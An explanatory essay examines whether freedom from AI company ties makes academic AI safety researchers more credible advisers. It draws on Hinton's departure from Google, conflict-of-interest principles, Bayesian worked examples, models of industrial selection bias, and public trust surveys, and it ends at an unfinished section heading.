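# Independence from AI companies as a source of academic safety researchers' credibility

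## The claim and the people it concerns

Academic safety researchers are university employees who study the risks of AI systems and how to reduce them. Besides publishing papers, they advise ministers, testify before legislatures, sit on expert panels and talk to journalists. Some work with AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In these roles they often meet, and sometimes contradict, employees of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop and sell advanced AI models. A common view is that the academics are more trustworthy advisers because their employers do not profit from AI.

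In its simplest form, the claim is that if a professor and an employee of an AI company disagree about whether the company's new model is dangerous, and they know equally much, a listener should lean towards the professor. The professor's salary doesn't depend on the answer, and the professor owns no shares whose price does. The employee has both salary and shares at stake.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, says more bluntly that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own AI products, for the same reasons that they cannot audit their own accounts and drug firms cannot approve their own drugs. The paper also promotes an evaluation method that relies on independent professionals, so its authors have a small stake in this claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, adds a reason to believe independent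 assessors. Auditors depend almost entirely on the reputation of their assessments for their income, so they have a motive to get the assessments right, provided that their pay does not depend on the result.

### Hinton and Google

The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google from 2013 to 2023, according to MIT's lecture notice *Are we creating alien beings?* When he left the part-time Google job in May 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and did not want to criticise Google, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*.

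Hinton gave interviewers two reasons why leaving Google would help, both reported in an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, *Heed the warning signs?* He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that". He also had good things to say about Google, and thought they would be "much more credible" after he left. The first reason concerns what an employee feels able to say, and the second concerns what an audience will believe. Hinton's good opinion of Google presumably didn't change when he left, but listeners had one less reason to discount it.

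On a July 2025 podcast episode, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton said he left Google because he was 75, could no longer program well and wanted to retire. His wish to talk about risks at one particular meeting determined only the exact date, and he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". His boss had offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked. Hinton declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself. This is one man's account of his own motives, two years later, but it makes the worry more precise, because Hinton expected to censor himself even with Google's permission to speak.

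### Believed and believable

Credibility can be perceived or warranted. Perceived credibility is how much an audience believes an adviser, and warranted credibility is how much it should, given the adviser's knowledge and incentives. A confident fraud can have high perceived credibility and no warranted credibility, while a careful company engineer may deserve more belief than a suspicious public will give.

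The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate focuses too much on how much people trust and too little on whether they should. In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she observed that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be very useful to swindlers. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gave the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff enough to hand him their money.

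What would well-placed trust in a scientist require? Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, give four necessary conditions for a member of the public to rely on a scientist for some claim:

1. The scientist believes the claim and communicates it honestly.
2. The member of the public treats the scientist's word as a strong reason, though one that other evidence could defeat, to believe the claim.
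3. The claim comes out of reliable research by the scientist.
4. The member of the public has good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the report honest.

Honesty and reliable research depend on the scientist. The other two conditions depend on the listener, and they matter too, because someone who picks an adviser by tossing a coin has not placed trust well, even if the adviser turns out to be excellent. A university affiliation matters mostly for the fourth condition. Few listeners can check a safety test themselves, and nobody can read an adviser's mind, but almost anyone can ask who pays the adviser.

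For questions on which public welfare depends, Irzık and Kurtulmus describe a fuller kind of trust. The public has grounds for it only if scientists also weigh possible errors roughly as the public would, and people have good reason to think they do. Any judgement on uncertain evidence can err in two ways. An AI evaluator can pass a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and which error is worse is partly a question of values. A company employee could therefore be competent and sincere and still demand more proof of danger than most citizens would want, and an academic could demand too little.

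Psychologists divide credibility similarly. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, distinguish an expert's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and they trace the idea to Aristotle, who wanted a speaker to have practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Persuasion researchers at Yale in the 1950s used two parts, expertness and trustworthiness. Two parts, knowledge and honesty, are enough here as well. An adviser has knowledge if they are in a position to know the answer, and honesty if they report what they know fully and fairly, with the audience's interests in view and without slanting it, even unknowingly.

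Independence from AI companies bears on a researcher's honesty, but it adds nothing to their knowledge and may well reduce it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that a company is often best placed to detect harm from its own product, because its staff are close to the product and hold the data. They also note that outsiders may regard the company's research as less legitimate than independent work. The simple version of the claim assumes that the professor and the employee know the same amount, which is often untrue in practice.

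### Four ways to depend on a company

An industry tie is any employment, funding, joint authorship, shareholding or advisory role that links a researcher to a company. Ties matter because they can make a researcher depend on an AI company for a job, research money, access to models and computing power, or the prospect of a future job.

Employment is the clearest case of dependence on an AI company. Salary and shares give employees a reason to want the company to do well, and contracts limit what they may disclose. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. An outsider who reads a reassuring paper from a company therefore cannot tell how many worrying ones the company withheld.

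Companies also pay for research at universities, through grants, fellowships and gifts. This money can bias a field even if no researcher bends results to please a funder. Suppose that half the groups in a field use methods that tend to find large risks and half use methods that tend to find small ones, all in good faith. A company that funds only the second half will get more papers that find small risks, even if it never interferes with the work. The funded researchers will also tend to win more promotions, and some will become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else's work. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. The funder biases the field by supporting honest researchers whose methods already favour the funder, and those researchers can truthfully say that no sponsor ever influenced their results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the example of heart medicine,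 where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

Access to models is harder to replace than money, because a researcher can look for another funder but only the developer can grant access to its unreleased model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that outside evaluators need both access and the developer's permission. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban from the platform or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for independent evaluation. Companies that invite evaluators typically give them only limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models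 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 by committing to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. This should give the evaluators more knowledge, but its effect on their independence is less clear. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports tensions over what the evaluators may publish and describes the whole practice as depending on the goodwill of a few companies.

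Researchers can depend on companies for computing power in a similar way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) gives the example of Lelapa AI, a South African firm that used free credits for Microsoft's cloud service to train a small language model on eight high-end graphics processors. Lelapa defined the problem, published independently and kept ownership of the model. But Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits, so the paper rates Lelapa's independence as only partial. A university group that runs its experiments on donated credits is in much the same position.

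A doctoral student who would like to work at an AI company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now, although the company has paid the student nothing and perhaps nobody there knows the student's name. This hope of a future job may be the most common of the four dependences among young researchers, and it is certainly the hardest to count, because it leaves no record.

Academics whose main employer is a university can still depend on AI companies for research money, access and career prospects. Some also hold a second post in industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, treats every such double affiliation as a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not the academic ever acts on it. Researchers can also keep their shares when they change employers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on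 the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that make it.

Hinton is an odd model for the independent professor. He told One Decision that he was now "responsible to nobody", and much of that freedom came from being retired. A thirty-year-old assistant professor with a Google grant, a pending request for model access and future job applications to consider does not have the same freedom.

### Conflicts of interest and what people do about them

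A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that could bias a person's judgement or reasonably appear to. The standard account comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, described it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a safety researcher, the primary interest is an accurate account of how dangerous a model is. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. Most of these are respectable, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest.

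Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour, so pointing one out is not an accusation. People told they have a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people affected by an expert decision cannot judge the work themselves, so they cannot follow the advice of others to judge the work and ignore the money. Those who can judge it may manage to do so only after the damage has happened.

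The rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, and therefore easier to regulate fairly. The committee did not think that money corrupts more. In AI safety, this focus leaves out the hope of a job at an AI company, as well as interests that have nothing to do with companies. A professor who is famous for warning about AI, or for scoffing at the warnings, would lose something by changing sides, even if no salary or shares depended on the answer.

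According to the committee, rules on conflicts of interest have two purposes: to keep professional judgement sound and to sustain public confidence in it. These correspond closely to warranted and perceived credibility, and a rule can serve one without the other. For example, requiring a form that nobody checks might reassure the public without making judgement any less biased.

The most common remedy is a declaration of interests, a signed list of the ties that might affect an adviser's judgement. Scientific journals ask authors for a version of it. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues name the charitable foundations that supported their work and state that Bak-Coleman has been a paid consultant to the United Nations. A declaration lets readers discount what they read, if they know by how much, but it does not remove the conflict. It also depends on the author's candour. *Industry Influence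 in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that disclosure in journals is entirely voluntary. That paper sorts ties into employment, collaboration and funding, none of which covers a job the researcher hopes to get.

Recusal is a stronger remedy, in which the adviser steps aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. A panel member who owns shares in Google might leave the room while the panel discusses a Google model. This works well when the decision concerns one company and other panel members understand the subject. But if the question is whether to regulate the whole industry, a researcher with ties to several companies would have to stay out altogether, and the panel might lose the person who knows most.

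Testing the claim takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can be used to identify when independence should make an adviser more believable. Surveys measure whom people say they trust on AI, and experiments test whether beliefs shift when the adviser's affiliation or funder changes, but both concern only perceived credibility. Records of expert panels and of hiring at AI safety institutes show whom governments choose, though seldom why. Counts of industry ties show how many academics are independent. Comparisons between researchers with and without ties come closest to testing whether credibility is warranted, because they can show a difference in conclusions, but they usually cannot establish its cause. Case reports can describe the effects of company money or overlapping roles in one place, but not how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

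## When freedom from company ties should make an adviser more believable

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own worth relying on. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help the novice choose:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
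3. appraisals of the two experts by other experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Freedom from company ties falls under interests and biases in Goldman's account, and the rule for using such evidence is cautious. A novice should trust one expert over another if the novice has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and no other reason to prefer either. Bias can distort even a sincere opinion. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom the defence regularly hires in a certain kind of lawsuit, and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony now.

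Goldman also cites a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap has at least two possible explanations. Analysts funded by drug companies may have made their conclusions more favourable, or the companies may have paid only for studies of drugs they expected to do well.

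An adviser's interests are often easier to look up than other signs of credibility, which are hard to use in AI safety. Credentials seldom distinguish a professor from a company researcher, since both may have doctorates from the same department. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate even without following the technical claims, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered. But a professor may leave an objection unanswered because the company holds the data needed to answer it, and an employee may do so because of a non-disclosure agreement.

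Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right town on the right day can see whether the prediction came true. The public can check some claims about AI in the same way, such as an adviser's prediction that users will get round a new model's safeguards within a week. But if a company withholds a model because an adviser warned that it would help terrorists build a weapon, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

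### How far one report should move a listener

Bayes' rule describes how a rational listener changes a belief after hearing a report. The listener asks how probable the report would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

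Suppose a listener is 70% confident that a new model is safe, which means odds of 7 to 3. An academic then tests the model and says it is safe. The academic gives the right verdict 75% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, so a verdict of "safe" is three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Hearing that verdict triples the listener's odds to 7 to 1, which raises their confidence to 87.5%.

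An insider, meaning an employee of the company that made the model, says "safe" 95% of the time when the model is safe and half the time when it is dangerous. The insider's "safe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and it raises the listener's probability that the model is safe to 0.82.

For warnings, the insider is more believable than the academic. The listener starts with a belief of 0.30 that the model is dangerous. If the academic says "dangerous", the likelihood ratio is again 3 and the belief rises to 0.56. The insider says "dangerous" 50% of the time when the model is dangerous and 5% of the time when it isn't, so the ratio is 10 and the belief rises to 0.81. The table shows these results alongside those for a third adviser, whose company gains from alarm.

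| Adviser | Says "safe" of a safe model | Says "safe" of a dangerous model | Belief in safety after "safe" | Belief in danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 75% | 25% | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| Insider | 95% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Insider whose company gains from alarm | 75% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The percentages are invented to show the logic, so the exact beliefs matter less than their order. With these numbers, independence helps most when the adviser is reassuring, but a listener should lean towards the professor in only one of the two possible disagreements. If the professor says "dangerous" and the employee says "safe", and their errors are unrelated, belief in danger rises from 0.30 to 0.40, towards the professor. If their answers are swapped, it rises from 0.30 to 0.59, towards the employee.

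The insider in the example is also right more often overall, 81.5% of the time against the academic's 75%. Most of the models are safe and the insider usually calls models safe, so many of the insider's correct verdicts are easy ones. A listener who only counted correct verdicts would prefer the insider even for reassurance, which would be a mistake. A useful track record has to count reassurances and warnings separately.

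Knowledge can make up for bias, though. Suppose better access to the model helps the insider catch more dangers, so that the insider wrongly calls fewer than about 32% of dangerous models safe, down from 50%. The insider's "safe" is then stronger evidence than the academic's. People who agree that a company is biased may still disagree about whether to believe its safety report, because they differ over how much more its staff can see.

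All this assumes that the listener knows who is an insider. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 policy paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of other technology companies. A reader who took all seventeen for disinterested academics would have had no reason to correct for industry ties.

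### Warnings against interest

Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the person who makes it, or their employer. An insider's warning is one such statement, so bias towards the company cannot explain it, as it could explain a reassurance. The warning carries so much weight in the example because false alarms are rare, at 5%, even though this insider misses half the dangers.

The technology industry has produced some warnings of this kind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children. The employees said that Meta deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. An earlier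 leak, by the former employee Frances Haugen, revealed internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. In both cases the public got documents, so it did not have to rely on the employees' word alone.

Companies have an obvious reason to stop such warnings, and they can do so through their control over publication and the restrictions in staff contracts. Suppose that the company in the example blocks four warnings in five. A warning that gets out still deserves the same weight, but the absence of a warning is now only weak evidence of safety. Hearing no warning from the insider would raise the listener's belief in safety from 0.70 to 0.82 without any blocking, but only to 0.72 with it.

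A warning can also serve a company's interest by advertising how powerful a model is or by supporting regulation that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. If such motives lead the insider to warn about 25% of safe models instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a warning falls from 10 to 2, and belief in danger after a warning falls from 0.81 to 0.46. That is lower than the 0.56 after the academic's warning.

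So a listener has to work out whose interests a warning harms. An engineer who reports a fault in their employer's newest product, against management's wishes, risks being fired and perhaps sued. An executive who says that AI in general could be catastrophic, and that careful companies should therefore build it, risks much less. Academics can also gain attention and donations by raising alarm, and when they do, listeners need to allow for that interest too.

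### Agreement among advisers who share a bias

If one insider's reassurance is weak, ten insiders' reassurances may be weak too. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers, even if the guru is usually right.

Let X and Y be two experts who both say that a model is safe. The likelihood ratio for their joint report is the product of two fractions:

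(P(X says safe | safe) ÷ P(X says safe | dangerous)) × (P(Y says safe | X says safe, and safe) ÷ P(Y says safe | X says safe, but dangerous)).

The first fraction is the value of X's report alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

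With the earlier numbers, two academics who both said "safe" would raise a listener's belief in safety to 0.95 if their errors were unrelated. Two insiders with unrelated errors would raise it to 0.89, which is still more than one academic would. But employees of one company may rely on the same internal tests and face the same launch date, which would tend to make them miss the same dangers. If they all missed exactly the same ones, ten employees saying "safe" would raise belief to 0.82, the same as one employee would. One employee and one academic together would raise it to 0.93.

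An outsider can therefore be worth adding to a panel of company experts even if the outsider is less accurate than any of them. Staff of a rival company might also help, since they have no reason to protect this particular model. They would help less on questions where all the companies may want the same answer, such as whether to regulate the industry.

Academics can also share the same errors. A hundred professors who all rely on one public benchmark have only a little more evidence than one who does. Goldman thinks a bias common to a whole field matters more than one expert's financial interest, partly because a novice will find it harder to see. For example, a field might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and reach their views more independently. An expert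 who starts from a colleague's argument can still add something by looking for objections the colleague missed.

### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

The discussion so far has treated bias as a property of the adviser, but research in medicine gives reason to doubt that this fully explains it. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) reports that reviews of drug trials consistently find that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, yet are at least as good methodologically, and sometimes better. If the sponsored researchers were faking data or doing careless work, their studies should score worse on methodology.

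Industrial selection could explain the pattern without either. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who proposed the idea in 2017, built a computer model to see whether it could work. The model, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto describe it, has the following steps:

1. Simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two options, such as two drugs, one of which is really better. They learn from their own results and from those of the colleagues with whom they communicate.
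2. Each scientist's method has a slant, which the model draws at random from a bell curve. Some methods make a drug look better than it is and some make it look worse. A wider curve represents a field with more diverse methods.
3. A company sets a threshold and funds every scientist whose method favours its product by more than that. The money makes those scientists more productive and changes nothing else about them.
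4. Scientists leave the field and new ones enter, so the mix of methods can change over time.

Holman and Bruner ran the model with communities of 20 scientists. Company funding quickly moved the community away from agreement on the better option, even when the funding and the threshold were low. This effect depended on scientists using diverse methods, the field rewarding merit, and the company being able to choose whom to fund. It was stronger where methods were more diverse, although philosophers of science have generally argued that diversity protects a field from bias.

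Company funding can make a literature look less certain about a harm without anyone changing their methods or results. Suppose 100 researchers study a harm that a certain kind of AI model really does cause, and each writes one paper a year. Fifty use a method that finds the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 40% of the time. Each year, 40 papers from the first group and 20 from the second report the harm, which is 60% of all papers. A company then funds the second group and triples its output to 150 papers, of which 60 report the harm. With the first group's 40, that makes 100 papers out of 200, so the literature now looks evenly divided.

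The problem gets worse with the next generation of researchers. Suppose they learn their methods from whoever publishes most, so that soon 25 researchers use the first method and 75 use the second. If company funding still triples the second group's output, only 44% of papers will report the harm. That share can fall to a minimum of 40%, when nobody uses the first method.

Public money may not help. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, an independent agency that funded scientists on merit strengthened the bias, because it judged merit by productivity, and company money had already made the scientists it funded more productive. In the example, an agency that distributed grants by number of papers would give the second group three quarters of its grants. In the simulations, an agency that ignored company-funded work when judging applicants did counteract the bias. Fernández Pinto and Fernández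 Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers' disclosures of company funding are unreliable.

The heart drugs mentioned earlier show that researchers can use different methods for innocent reasons. Some researchers measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they reasonably believed lead to heart attacks, and found that the drugs worked very well. According to Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased them. The drug companies had funded the first kind of study. An AI company could similarly fund researchers who count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not those who test whether people can still get dangerous help from it.

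Industrial selection complicates the case for trusting independent academics. A funded researcher in the example is as reliable as before the grant, so it would be a mistake to discount that person's own results because of the money. But a professor with no company ties who reads the literature and honestly reports that the studies are evenly split still passes the company's influence on to the listener.

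Companies can use access to data, as well as money, to select researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration on the effects of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. Its two academic leaders already had ties to Meta, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Taking part gave the academics larger data sets than their colleagues could get, and top journals prefer large data sets.

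### What companies publish and what they pay others to study

Companies also shape the evidence by choosing which of their own results to release. Suppose a safety test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A company runs it five times on a new model and publishes one reassuring result if it gets any. Even if the model is dangerous, at least one test has a 67% chance of missing the danger. A reader who was 70% confident that the model is safe, and who thinks the published test was the only one, will become 90% confident. A reader who knew about the other tests and the company's habits would be only 78% confident.

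Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a possible case, a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms at that time, so the ban may have had little to do with the decline. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper about a failed measure against hate speech, and they suspect that the company had tried other measures. They admit that this is a guess, but outsiders have no way to check it.

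A company can also choose its standards of proof. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. The 2020 election project applied a stricter standard to possible harms, with a correction for the number of outcomes tested. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Before the correction, chance alone would have produced such a result 1.5% of the time, but the corrected figure was 7.6%, and the researchers called the effect not significant. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so if there is a fault, it is in using a looser standard for benefits.

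A company can mislead policymakers without doing any research of its own, by publicising independent studies that happen to suit it. Weatherall and colleagues modelled the tobacco industry's use of this tactic. In their model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist also shows them every real result that makes the new treatment look worse. Under many settings, the scientists all came to believe that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was not.

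The trick relies on small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient trials will wrongly make it look worse than the old one. With a thousand patients, fewer than one trial in a thousand will. In the model, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists and when the scientists ran larger studies. Adding scientists did not generally help if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists produced more misleading results for the propagandist to share. A fast-growing field of small, noisy studies would likewise give a propagandist many misleading results to choose from.

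Journalists could unintentionally slow the policymakers' progress towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who, in each round, passed on one result in favour of the new treatment and one against it. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but balanced reporting never made them more accurate than random reporting did, and often made them less accurate. A parliamentary hearing that always invites one professor and one company employee may have the same effect.

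A company that wants to avoid regulation may only need to delay it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that any powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in making the evidence unclear, so that it can deny risks and put off action. Evenly divided research would serve that purpose nearly as well as research that favoured the industry.

The remaining method is to pay for good research on a different question. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity. The research was often sound, and lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but the research drew attention away from sugary drinks. Similarly, tobacco companies supported research that correctly identified asbestos as a cause of lung cancer.

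O'Connor and Freeborn show that distraction can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone may sneeze because of a cold or because the pollen count is high. Learning that the pollen count is high should lower our belief that they have a cold, because the pollen already explains the sneeze. Similarly, learning that lack of exercise causes more obesity than people had thought can rationally lower someone's belief that sugar causes it.

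Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies use distraction to shift blame from their products to users. Facebook, for instance, produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. An AI company could likewise fund research on criminals who misuse chatbots, but none on its own training methods. But the sneezing argument applies only when the effect to be explained has already happened. Many of the gravest risks that safety researchers study have not yet caused any harm, and evidence about one possible cause of a future disaster gives no reason to doubt another. For those risks, distraction would have to work by using up researchers' time and the public's attention.

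### How far to trust the models

Simulations like these are agent-based models, in which simple rules for individuals produce patterns in a group. Sociologists who model science have tended to check their simulations against data. Philosophers have mostly preferred abstract and highly idealised ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). Holman and Bruner's graphs don't measure how biased AI safety research is.

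Their model assumes that the company knows in advance how likely each scientist is to produce a favourable result, which not even the scientists know about themselves. To fix this weakness, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto revised the model so that the company has to learn by funding people and watching what they find. The company still disrupted the scientific consensus, and did so more easily when methods were more diverse. A funder that chose scientists at random seemed to counteract the effect.

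*Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) used a less simplified model with deliberately optimistic assumptions about the scientists. In this model, industry could steer scientists towards uninformative experiments or let only misleading results through. Schöppl concluded that both kinds of influence remained a plausible threat.

A result that survives such changes can still fail to describe the world. In Rubin and Šešelja's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Dunja Šešelja points to a famous model in which mild preferences about neighbours are enough to segregate a city. That result is very robust, but real cities may have become segregated mainly because of institutional racism, which the model leaves out. She would treat a model that nobody has compared with data as a source of hypotheses. Hannah Rubin defends a more limited use of models, as counterexamples.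 One coherent model in which company money corrupts a field without corrupting any researcher is enough to refute the common assumption that it can do so only by corrupting researchers. Such a model also shows that ethics training and declarations of interest may not be enough.

Rubin's use seems the right one here. Industrial selection could happen in AI safety, but how much happens depends on facts that no simulation contains, such as how many researchers companies fund. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit industrial selection by narrowing the range of methods. AI safety has no method as settled as the standard drug trial, so companies have more room to choose methods that favour them, which seems to make industrial selection easier.

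The Bayesian example assumes that the listener knows everyone's error rates, but real listeners have to guess them. Someone who decides that company employees always lie will ignore their warnings as well as their reassurances, and so will discard the most informative report in the table. Weatherall and colleagues note that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

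Defenders of company funding can object that it also pays for research nobody else would fund. The example of the hundred researchers partly supports them. The grants lowered the share of papers that reported the harm from 60% to 50%, but raised the number of such papers from 60 to 100. A reader who sorted the papers by method, instead of counting them, would have gained a hundred extra studies and lost nothing. If the second group had been the only people working on the subject, and could not have worked without the company, the grants would have produced 60 papers that found the harm instead of none. The tobacco industry funded asbestos research for a cynical purpose, but the link between asbestos and lung cancer was real and worth establishing.

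Even people who agree about the mechanisms therefore disagree about how far to separate companies from research. O'Connor and Freeborn want policies that separate industry from science more strictly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include O'Connor, stop short of "an absolute firewall", because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get. In AI safety, this objection to strict separation is probably strongest for work on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot do unless the company agrees.

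The argument is weaker as a defence of letting the company choose the researchers. If the company in the example had tripled the output of both groups, there would have been 300 papers, and 60% would still have reported the harm. A company that wanted to pay for neglected research without biasing the field could give the money to an independent body, which could draw lots among the competent applicants. Allocating access to an unreleased model this way would be harder, because the company would have to let in people it would never have picked.

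## What surveys say about whom people trust on AI

In autumn 2025 the consultancy Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). AI researchers at universities came first. International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also did well. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Other polls have covered trust and AI, but this one is the most relevant to the claim about academic safety researchers because its question was about guidance on safety and its options listed university and company experts separately.

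The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, commissioned the poll reported in its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 69% chose university researchers, non-profit researchers or international bodies, while AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower. The 69% combines three kinds of adviser, so support for university researchers alone is at most 69%.

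In the poll, 57% thought that AI as capable as skilled human experts should never be built, or should wait until it was safe and controllable. Another 17% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette lists university researchers among the most trusted sources for both groups, although the second group was more likely than others to get its information from AI companies.

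Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The preference disappeared among the 15% who got seven or fewer right. They trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and company executives and engineers equally, and thought the companies developing advanced AI should be the ones to decide whether and how to develop it.

The poll does not establish that people come to prefer professors as they learn about AI. 15% of 2,000 is only about 300 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the poll could have missed a modest preference. The group was also younger and less educated than the rest, and either difference might explain its trust in companies. Knowledge did not reliably increase trust in anyone either, since 26% of the top scorers trusted nobody.

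The sponsor's campaigning is another reason for caution. Bryson Gillette described the controversy over advanced AI fairly evenly, giving proponents' views of its benefits and critics' views of its risks. But respondents also rated a list of reasons not to develop advanced AI, including possible human extinction. If the question about trust came afterwards, as it does in Bryson Gillette's presentation of the results, people may have been less willing than usual to trust a company.

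### A poll by an AI company

Anthropic's interests are very different from the Future of Life Institute's, but its poll also found little trust in AI companies. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the poll. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

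Anthropic would presumably have preferred a better result for AI companies, so this finding deserves some extra weight. The result does partly serve Anthropic's interests, since the company presents it alongside its own proposal for mandatory independent safety testing. Still, Anthropic and a campaign group that criticises AI companies both found that people trusted outside experts more than the companies, and they are unlikely to have both got this result by slanting their questions.

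The 43% is hard to apply to academics, though. Respondents might have taken "independent experts" to mean professors, retired engineers or think tank analysts. The phrase also implies that the experts have no stake in the answer, which a listener would want to find out about a real adviser. Respondents might have trusted a professor with a Google grant less.

The very large sample reduces the national margin of error to 0.6 points, but that margin accounts only for random sampling error. Sample size doesn't make a vague answer option clearer or correct for differences between YouGov's online panel and other Americans that the weighting misses.

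### University scientists and industry scientists

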